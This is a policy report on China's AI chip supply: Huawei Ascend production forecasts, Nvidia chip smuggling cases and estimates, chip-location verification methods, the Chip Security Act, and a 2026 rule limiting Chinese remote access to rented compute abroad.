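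SMIC's production also depends on foreign equipment. The company prints its 7-nanometre chips on older ASML machines, and both SMIC and CXMT have bought years' worth of foreign tools ahead of new controls. According to SemiAnalysis, Japan and the Netherlands often matched new American rules about six months late, or not at all, and Chinese companies rushed to order tools in the meantime.

### How many chips in 2026?

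Epoch AI bases its estimate on the memory each chip uses. The last column divides Epoch AI's total of 880,000 H100e among the four groups.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Mostly stockpiled Samsung HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

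The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated Huawei's 2026 output at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents and American output at 6.89 million, figures that Feith quoted to the Senate. At 8-bit speeds, Huawei's range equals roughly 140,000 to 370,000 H100e, less than half of Epoch AI's figure. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts China's output at 1 to 2 percent of America's.

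SemiAnalysis was optimistic only about dies, though it is often counted among the optimists. Its estimate of 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs is equal to little more than 200,000 H100 equivalents, well within IFP's range. Its figure of more than 5 million assumes Huawei has unlimited memory.

The forecasts differ mostly in which types of memory they include. Epoch AI's 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM come to about 53,000 B300-equivalents, slightly below the bottom of IFP's range. The rest of Epoch AI's total comes from old stock, smuggled HBM and, above all, the 950PR. IFP made its estimate in October 2025, before the 950PR went into mass production. SemiAnalysis had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for serving leading models at scale.

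Huawei uses the 950PR, which has slow memory, for prefill, the stage when a model reads the whole prompt at once. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory, so slow memory matters less than it does in decode, when the model writes its answer piece by piece. Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which does decode. The 950PR's total of 380,000 H100e therefore depends on Huawei reaching its production target of 750,000 chips and on their owners having enough prompts to keep them busy.

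Even the high forecasts for Huawei come to less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, assumed 2 million Huawei chips that year and also arrived at about 4 percent.

China never had access to Nvidia's whole output. By ChinaTalk's count, it legally bought 460,000 H100e over more than five years. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei will make nearly twice that in 2026 alone, including about 500,000 H100e in chips that probably use Chinese memory (the 950PR and part of the 950DT line). Home production can already replace past legal imports, at least on paper, but it can't supply all that Chinese developers would buy today if they could.

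For later years, Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia and a Huawei that uses only Chinese HBM into two parts:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte.

In 2026, Nvidia has a 73-fold lead in memory supply and a 2.7-fold lead in chip performance, so its output is nearly 200 times what Huawei can make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). By 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11-fold, but the performance gap grows to 9-fold because Nvidia's chips improve faster, leaving Nvidia's output about 100 times Huawei's. Huawei would then make about 1 million H100 equivalents a year with Chinese HBM. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million, still fewer than Nvidia will ship in 2026.

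### Comparing the chips themselves

Published tables often make Huawei's chips look worse than they are. Nvidia often quotes a "sparse" speed, which assumes that half the numbers in certain calculations are zeros that the chip can skip. This is twice the "dense" speed, which counts every operation. Tom's Hardware compares the H200's sparse speed of 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second with the Ascend 960DT's dense speed of 2,000 trillion and concludes that Huawei is far behind, but the two chips are level in dense speed. The table in this section gives only dense speeds.

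| Chip | Release | 8-bit operations a second, in trillions | Memory speed, terabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 1,979 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | about 4,500 | 8.0 |
| Nvidia R200 | late 2026 | 17,500 | about 20 |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1,000 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | 2,000 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3,600 | 14.4 |
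| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7,200 | 38.4 |

The figures for future chips are Huawei's own targets. IFP had expected no rival to the H200 before the end of 2027, but Huawei has since brought the 960DT forward by about nine months. If it arrives on time, three years after the H200 came out, it will match the H200's arithmetic speed and have twice its memory speed.

Nvidia's lead in arithmetic speed comes partly from TSMC, which fits about 224 million transistors on a square millimetre, while SMIC fits 113 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at about half of TSMC's density through 2030 because it can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Huawei's long-term answer is to stack two layers of processor circuits, a technique called LogicFolding. It has started with phone chips, which are small and run cool. Stacking lowers yield because both dies must work. If 70 percent of small dies work, about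 half of two-die stacks will, but if only 12 percent of large dies work, little more than 1 percent of stacks will. Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in its Ascend AI chips before 2030.

### Linking more chips together

Until then, Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. A large model has to be split across many chips, which exchange results constantly and sit idle when the data arrive late. Nvidia links 72 chips in one rack so tightly that they can work almost as one. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 does the same with 384 Ascend 910Cs spread across 16 racks. On paper it has about 300 H100e of computing power, against about 165 for one rack of B300s.

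The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will connect 8,192 chips in 128 racks. About 25 Nvidia racks would provide the same 8-bit computing power. Copper cables only work over short distances, so Huawei joins its racks with optical links, which use power and floor space and add more parts that can fail. If each chip broke down once in five years on average, a system this size would lose one about every five hours. Tom's Hardware expects much lower performance per watt than Nvidia's, which would discourage buyers abroad. Efficiency matters less in China, which has electricity to spare and few other chips to choose from.

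Networking also gets harder with size. In an Nvidia rack, all 72 chips can send data at the full 900 gigabytes a second each at the same time, but the speed drops to 100 for traffic leaving the rack. Huawei can't give 8,192 chips equal access to one another, so it arranges them in layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in total. Nearby chips exchange data quickly, but messages between distant chips share links that may be congested.

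Huawei's system suits some work better than others. Many recent models consist of a large number of specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few for each piece of text. Operators can spread the experts over many chips, and the messages between them are mostly tiny, so a slow link does less harm. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the system suits other workloads, because Huawei has not published how much data can cross from one half of it to the other.

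Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 linked systems of various sizes to over 370 customers, and its largest design can hold a million processors, according to The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*. Linking chips doesn't increase the supply, and a single cluster of a million would take two thirds of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026. Clusters let one favoured lab train a larger model but leave fewer chips for other users.

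### Moving off CUDA

A buyer who switches from Nvidia to Huawei also has to switch software. Most developers write their models in PyTorch, a toolkit that works with several brands of chip. PyTorch relies on thousands of small programs, called kernels, that carry out each operation on a particular chip. Nvidia's kernels are part of CUDA, a set of programming tools it has refined for nearly two decades. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018.

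To move a model from Nvidia to Ascend chips, engineers replace the CUDA kernels with CANN versions and rewrite any that they had tuned by hand. They then divide the model among the chips differently and check that it still gives the same results. A mediocre conversion can make the model run much more slowly. Epoch AI notes that when SemiAnalysis tested two programs for running models on the same Nvidia rack, one produced almost five times as much text as the other. That gap is larger than the difference in 8-bit speed between a B300 and an Ascend 950.

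Running a finished model on home-made chips is easier than training one on them. A finished model is a set of numbers that can be moved to another brand of chip. Anthropic, for example, served Claude 4 on Nvidia, Google and Amazon hardware. Training requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks, and a fault in one can stop them all. According to IFP, Huawei's software malfunctions often and is hard to repair, especially in large clusters. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

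Huawei has tried to make it easier to switch from Nvidia's software. The Ascend 950 can execute instructions in the same style as Nvidia's chips, which should make CUDA programs easier to adapt, and Huawei has published much of CANN's code so that others can fix it. Labs that can't get Nvidia chips also have a reason to find and report CANN's faults. Inc. Russia reported that DeepSeek released software tuned for the 950DT in late November 2026. But Huawei counts only 5,270 active developers a month, and in September the leading Chinese labs still trained their models largely on Nvidia chips, though they were running more of their finished models on Chinese hardware.

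## How much computing power is smuggled, and how does anyone know?

Some of the Nvidia chips that Chinese labs train on entered the country illegally. Nobody records smuggled goods, so every estimate starts with the cases that investigators and journalists have found and adds a guess about the rest. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed, estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about as much as the American lab xAI had at the time and more than the 460,000 H100e of legal purchases in ChinaTalk's count. It would be roughly a third of China's computing power.

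### How the chips get there

Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will run them. Many others go through a server builder such as Super Micro or Dell, then a distributor, then one of many small resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does unless they know that it plans to divert the chips. They must not deliberately avoid finding out, and they must ask questions if they see warning signs, but each extra sale makes the chips harder to trace.

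In the schemes that American prosecutors have described, a company in Southeast Asia bought the servers, supposedly for use there, and brokers or freight companies moved them on to China. Malaysia and Singapore come up most often, partly because exporters needed no licence to ship advanced chips to either country until November 19, 2026. The Southeast Asian company may be a shell or a working cloud provider. A cloud provider can divert far more because it has an ordinary reason to order thousands of chips and can keep some of them.

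Selling these chips inside China is legal, so the last step in smuggling them happens fairly openly. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, 2025).

### What prosecutors have proved

By November 2026, American prosecutors had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. Most of the large cases are unresolved.

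| Case | Allegation | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | A pass-through company bought $2.5 billion in servers, most of them for China | One guilty plea; one defendant denies the charges; one is a fugitive |
| Greg Lui | Over $300 million in servers went to China | Arrested October 1; charges unproven |
| Aperia (Singapore) | Fraud in server deals worth $390 million | Five people and six companies face charges |
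| Megaspeed | Possible diversion of Nvidia chips | No charges; investigations continue |

In March 2026, prosecutors in the Super Micro case charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Super Micro is not a defendant. The $2.5 billion is what the pass-through company spent in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million in servers went to China during a few weeks in April and May 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. On October 8, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice, as AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported. His plea confirms that a conspiracy existed but not how many servers reached China.

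Prosecutors accuse Lui, who owns the California company Earthmade Computer, of shipping servers through Malaysia and Singapore with false papers in 2023 and 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. One order was for 27 servers with H100 chips, at about $7.6 million. If each server held eight chips, $300 million would have bought about 8,500 H100s at the same price per server. This is a rough estimate because the shipments also included older chips.

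The Singapore case concerns fraud, not American export rules. Prosecutors accuse Aperia International and related firms of making false representations about servers that went to Malaysia and perhaps further. On November 13 they charged a fifth person over 917 servers that two other companies had bought from Aperia, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal inquiry, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*.

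On November 23 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Megaspeed says it obeys export law and has hired an American law firm to count its chips. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that the chips had left the country, though its trade ministry is still investigating, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

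Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks Megaspeed's listing will have almost no effect because BIS left out a designation that would extend it to foreign-made goods, which include most of Nvidia's chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate rule already covers advanced chips made anywhere, and that Megaspeed's licence applications now face a presumption of denial.

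### From known cases to an estimate

Epoch AI built a database of alleged chip diversions from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The diversions total about 157,000 chips, equivalent in computing power to 282,000 H100s. Nearly 90 percent of that computing power comes from two cases. The Super Micro case, which has produced one guilty plea, accounts for 141,000 H100 equivalents, and the Megaspeed case, in which no charges have been brought, accounts for 111,000.

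Epoch AI then lowered the count. It assumed that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It also took off about a fifth for errors in the reports. Using the midpoint of each range, the corrected total is

(0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000 H100e.

Some smuggling goes undetected, so the last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of smuggled chips that investigators or reporters have found. Epoch AI's median rate is about 25 percent, which gives roughly 610,000 H100e. Its full model, which repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain input instead of using midpoints, gives a median of 530,000.

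| Detection rate | H100e without corrections | H100e with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

Detection rates of 10 and 80 percent give corrected totals close to the ends of Epoch AI's own 90 percent interval for this method (180,000 to 1.6 million), so most of the spread comes from the detection rate. Epoch AI puts the upper limit for that rate at 80 percent in the main text but 60 percent in a footnote. At 60 percent, the corrected total would be about 255,000.

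The evidence for a 25 percent detection rate is thin. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. If 25 percent is right, undetected schemes moved about 460,000 H100 equivalents, three times as much as the known ones. Moving that much would take nearly 200 deals the size of the largest broker's order that CNAS describes (2,400 H100s for $120 million), or a few more schemes as big as Super Micro's.

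Lui's alleged shipments in 2023 and 2024 were among those still hidden when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026. Prosecutors did not announce charges until that October. The shipments, about 8,500 H100e, would add only 3 percent to the count.

### Counting the sellers instead

Epoch AI also worked from the Chinese end, multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips. Epoch AI also assumed that 82 percent of smuggled chips go through such sellers, while the final users arrange the rest themselves. That gives

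75 × 1,560 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips in 2024.

A few very large sellers could push the total much higher. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of chips in the three months after Washington restricted the H20, and that one seller handled almost $400 million of them. Epoch AI allowed for sellers of that size in 2025. Its median estimate from this method is 700,000 H100e over both years, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

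Epoch AI combined the methods by repeatedly drawing one value from each and averaging the pair, with more weight on the diversion cases. The result, 660,000, is higher than a weighted average of the two medians because very high draws raised many of the averages. About 480,000 of the total arrived in 2025.

Averaging the two methods also narrows the range, because a very high draw from one is usually combined with a more moderate draw from the other. This is reasonable if their errors are unrelated. But both methods rely on some of the same press investigations, and some of the chips the Financial Times found on sale may have come from the Super Micro scheme, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

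### Do other estimates confirm it?

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at the equivalent of 452,000 H100 chips, with an interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI's estimate is well inside that interval. It is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch AI assumed faster chips, with Blackwell models making up about half of the 2025 total.

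This agreement is weak evidence because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran a similar model for 2025. Epoch AI took its ranges for sellers and volumes from CNAS, which is why the simple calculation for 2024 is so close to 140,000. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical seller handles, all three estimates would be off in the same direction. The estimates are also sensitive to single cases. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Super Micro charges became public.

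CNAS also made a rough check that did not depend on its model. Where online sellers stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for separate cards about 400. Applied to all the listings, those averages implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers may advertise chips they don't have, or list the same ones twice.

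The corrected count of alleged diversion, 153,000 H100e, equals a third of China's legal purchases, even with nothing added for undetected cases. In October 2026 Nvidia said that the authorities and the press had found only a negligible amount of diversion compared with the computing power China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). That is hard to accept unless the main allegations turn out to be false.

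### What a smuggled chip is worth

Epoch AI estimates that buyers in China pay about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price for smuggled chips. In one deal, chips worth about $50 million at the normal price sold for $103 million. The markup may have grown, because server prices in mainland China have risen steeply. Even at double the price, a developer may still prefer smuggled chips to Chinese ones.

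Buyers also lose the maker's support. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of smuggled chips, and that it is unclear how easily other engineers could repair one. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of the chips a year. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would need about 45 replacements a year. Faults in the network and software are probably harder to deal with than dead chips without Nvidia's engineers.

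Many smuggled chips arrive in lots too small to train a leading model. One seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, which is enough to run a model for customers. A developer that buys many such lots may end up with different kinds of chips and no fast network to connect them.

Large diversions could solve that problem. At Epoch AI's average price for the Super Micro servers, the $510 million worth allegedly diverted in spring 2025 would have contained about 16,000 chips. That many chips in one building could train a large model. Public reports don't make clear whether they went to one buyer or dozens.

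### Inspections, paperwork and informants

The export rules depend on officials being able to check who has a chip after it is sold, but Ansari points out that the rules give them no way to do this.

The most direct method is an end-use check, in which officials visit the buyer and look for the chips. They may find an empty room or far fewer machines than the company bought, but a well-prepared buyer can fool them. According to the Super Micro indictment, Sun helped stage dummy servers for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, after the real ones had gone to China (The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* describes the charges). Inspectors can make such deception harder by switching the machines on and using the chips' built-in cryptographic keys to identify them.

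Inspectors also need to know which chips should be there, but export filings list everything a company has received over time, not what it holds now. Visits take staff that BIS doesn't have. CNAS put BIS's annual budget for export enforcement at $55 million, while smugglers probably made $140 million from three reported cases.

Avellar and Grunewald describe a cheaper check. BIS would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner a day or two to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If a share *p* of the owner's chips is missing, the chance that *n* requests will catch at least one is

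1 − (1 − p)^n.

If Megaspeed had lost 37 percent of its chips, as the press figures imply, five requests would have had a 90 percent chance of revealing the loss. For a company missing only 1 percent, BIS would need about 230 requests for the same chance. BIS would also need a register of who owns which chips.

Tracking paperwork means comparing licences, invoices, shipping records and warehouse logs for the same goods. It can catch an exporter that sells directly to a forbidden customer, or a shipment that arrives with goods missing. It works poorly against forged documents and shell companies, and Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as low. In the Lui case, a packing list showed the 27 servers going to Kuala Lumpur. But an alleged accomplice later emailed a Malaysian official that all of them had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme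 sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*.

People inside a scheme may know who the real customer is, a fact that an inspector or auditor can easily miss. The Singapore investigation began with an anonymous tip, according to HeadTopics' *Singapore charges fifth person in Nvidia chips fraud case*. CNAS wants Congress to reward informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission already does. The commission pays them 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty, and its programme has helped to collect between $7 billion and $22 billion since 2011.

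CNAS believes that several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of over $200 million, so an informant might earn $20 million to $60 million. But rewards don't help if everyone involved is loyal or afraid, and a tip may come only after the chips are gone.

### Locating a chip by network delay

Software can also check where a chip is while it is running. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and they have to go there and back, so

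greatest possible distance = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. It can't be in mainland China, which is roughly four times that distance from Singapore. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may be busy.

Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues explain in *5G CATS* (2026) that the verifier has to accept some slow replies to avoid accusing honest owners, and that each extra millisecond it allows lets a smuggler keep a chip about 100 kilometres farther away by fibre. They simulated chips that replied over an ordinary 5G connection and found that honest replies varied by about 39 milliseconds, enough to hide a chip almost 4,000 kilometres away. With a special low-delay 5G service, the variation fell to 2.6 milliseconds, and the system rejected every reply relayed from 300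 kilometres away. But this design needs a radio inside the chip's package, and the team has tested it only in simulations with one device on an otherwise empty network.

Delay checks miss chips in transit or in storage. If a chip stops replying, the verifier can't tell whether it is in China, broken or switched off. The method also does little about chips already in China, whose owners have no reason to install the software. Its main advantages are that it can cover every connected chip and costs little. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers.

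Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. On November 30, 2026, the company announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) puts the tool's coverage at just over 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery but has not announced any penalty for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that whoever runs the servers can disable or remove such software.

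### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make chip tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to locate or count advanced chips sent abroad. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the idea untested and potentially infeasible. But Bill Foster, a House co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

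On December 3, 2026, the last senior lawmaker whose approval the bill needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress still has to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

The effect of the Chip Security Act will depend on what the Commerce Department accepts as proof. As drafted, the act allows inspections, sworn statements from companies or signals from the chips. If officials accept sworn statements, the law will add little to the paperwork that smugglers already falsify. Even the strictest version would locate chips but not disable them. Foster plans to propose a tougher law in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect.

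## How much computing power can be rented abroad, and can that be stopped?

ByteDance's engineers log in from China to use Nvidia chips in Malaysia. The chips' owner is not Chinese, and a location check would not flag them because they are at the location listed in their export papers. This kind of remote access appeared to be legal until November 2026, and by ChinaTalk's central estimate it gave Chinese developers more computing power than any other route.

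### Why renting was legal

American export rules apply when someone sends goods, software or technology to another country, or transfers them within a foreign country. A company that rents out computing power does neither, because the customer sends in code and data and gets results back while the chip stays with its owner. BIS took this view in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

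The headquarters test of October 2023, which covered chips exported "for an entity" based in China, still seemed to let Chinese companies rent chips abroad. ByteDance could not freely buy H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia, but a Malaysian or American company could buy them and rent them to ByteDance. National Law Review points out that BIS had not said whether chips that served a Chinese customer over a network were "for" that customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became four of the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips.

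In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and put some limits on cloud access. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### From cloud accounts to whole data centres

A customer that needs a few chips for a few days can open a cloud account and pay by the hour. Larger customers reserve blocks of chips, and in Southeast Asia they often do so for five to seven years. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, gives two examples. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train models for finance and science. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 Blackwell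 B200 chips.

Tencent's deal works out at $80,000 a chip. In late October 2026, a Blackwell chip cost about $375,000 at mainland server prices, assuming eight chips to a server. The comparison is loose, because mainland prices had risen steeply since the deal and Tencent is only renting its chips. Still, a company that can rent on such terms has little reason to smuggle chips.

At the largest scale, a cloud company sets up a cluster or a whole data centre for one Chinese customer. ByteDance's main cluster of this kind is with the American cloud company Oracle in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk also mentions a ByteDance project with a smaller firm, Aolani Cloud. Johor has cheap electricity and good undersea cables, and 16 of Malaysia's 27 new data centres are there, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*.

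By renting a dedicated cluster, ByteDance avoids the mixed batches and missing support that come with smuggled chips, but it has no claim to the hardware. If the owner loses the right to serve Chinese customers, ByteDance keeps only the models it has already trained.

### How much Chinese companies rent

ChinaTalk's median estimate for rented capacity in April 2026 was 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That was about 37 percent of its estimated total of 2.8 million H100e for China.

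The estimate comes from a simulation that gives each known cluster a range of possible sizes. INF Tech's range is narrow because its chip count is public. The ByteDance cluster in Johor has the largest effect on the result. ChinaTalk then added ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and press reports, and applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals.

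That multiplier is a guess, as is the detection rate in the smuggling estimates, but cloud companies could supply a better number for the multiplier. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their capacity serves Chinese companies, and none would say. It knew even less about neoclouds, though it had heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing them for capacity.

In a companion article, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese labs would need about 2.8 million H100e to train and run their models, about the same as the first article's total. This agreement supports the total but not the rented share, because overstating rentals by 300,000 H100e and understating smuggling by the same amount would leave the total unchanged. The Institute for Progress expected rentals to make up a smaller share, about 24 percent of China's computing power by the end of 2026, with three quarters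 of the rented capacity in Southeast Asia.

### Does distance prevent training?

Chinese companies can almost certainly use their rented chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts it because of latency, the network delay between China and the data centre. If ChinaTalk were right, a million rented H100e would be useful mainly for running finished models.

Training needs very short delays only between the chips that share a model, and in a rented cluster those are all in one place. The engineers in China only have to send the data and code, watch the run and collect the finished model. Johor is about 2,600 kilometres from Shenzhen, so a message and its reply take at least 26 milliseconds, which makes no practical difference to a run that lasts for weeks.

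Moving the data isn't a serious obstacle either. Suppose a developer has 60 terabytes of training text and a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second. Sending it all takes

60 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits a second = 48,000 seconds,

or a little over 13 hours. A finished model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would come back in under half an hour.

Network delay would be a problem if a developer split one training run between Johor and Shenzhen. If the two sites exchanged data ten times a second, the chips would spend at least a quarter of their time waiting. A developer can avoid this by keeping each run at one site. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Short delays also matter little for chatbots, because a model usually takes seconds to write an answer.

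A ChinaTalk reader who raised the same objection suggested that China's limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger barrier to training AI models overseas. Secrecy is another concern, because the data centre's operator could in principle watch what its customers do. Some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, need chips on site.

### The arguments over closing access

One argument for closing access is that letting ByteDance use a Blackwell chip remotely defeats most of the purpose of stopping it from buying one. Washington blocks the purchase because of what ByteDance or the Chinese military might do with the chip. Another argument is that rented chips help Chinese labs compete with the American companies that the controls are partly meant to protect. A third is that renting weakens Washington's position in trade talks, because a licence for the older H200 is worth less to a company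 that can already rent something better.

Tan also gives several reasons for leaving access open. One is that renting could let American intelligence agencies see what Chinese labs are doing, because American surveillance law lets the government collect information on foreigners abroad from American cloud companies. This argument is much stronger for Oracle's data centres than for those of a Malaysian or Japanese company. Tan thinks Chinese customers prefer data centres outside the United States because of this surveillance.

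Restricting rentals could also reduce American companies' revenue. The large American cloud companies have invested more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity. Data-centre owners might switch to Chinese chips if American ones came with burdensome customer checks, but that risk is distant while Huawei can't meet demand in China.

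A stronger argument for allowing rentals is that they give Washington leverage. It can cut off rented chips quickly if Chinese AI becomes more threatening, but only once, and Beijing would respond by pushing harder for home production. Beijing might also retaliate, as it did with rare earths after BIS extended the Entity List to subsidiaries in 2025. But the longer Washington waits, the more models Chinese developers can train on rented chips, and it can't take those models back.

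Rentals vary widely in size. INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one, while Tencent's order was more than six times as large. Some critics of controls also argue that individual rentals are small, but this is true only of some, such as INF Tech's.

Tan concluded in May that Washington would eventually have to restrict cloud access if it kept trying to hold back Chinese AI, and suggested checking customers above a certain size. BIS did roughly that six months later.

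### The threshold in the November rule

BIS released the rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. The bureau announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. The law firm WilmerHale reads the wording as a sign of disagreement within the government (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

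An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies based in China, Macau or another D:5 country access to more than 12 million TPP. An exporter counts as knowing this if it is aware that it is highly probable. The limit is low, at less than half the 26.9 million TPP a year that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy without a licence.

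| Chips available to Chinese customers | Total TPP | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 757 H100s | 11.98 million | Just under |
| Four GB300 racks (288 chips) | 15.6 million | 1.3 |
| INF Tech's 2,300 chips, counted as B200s | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent's 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 |

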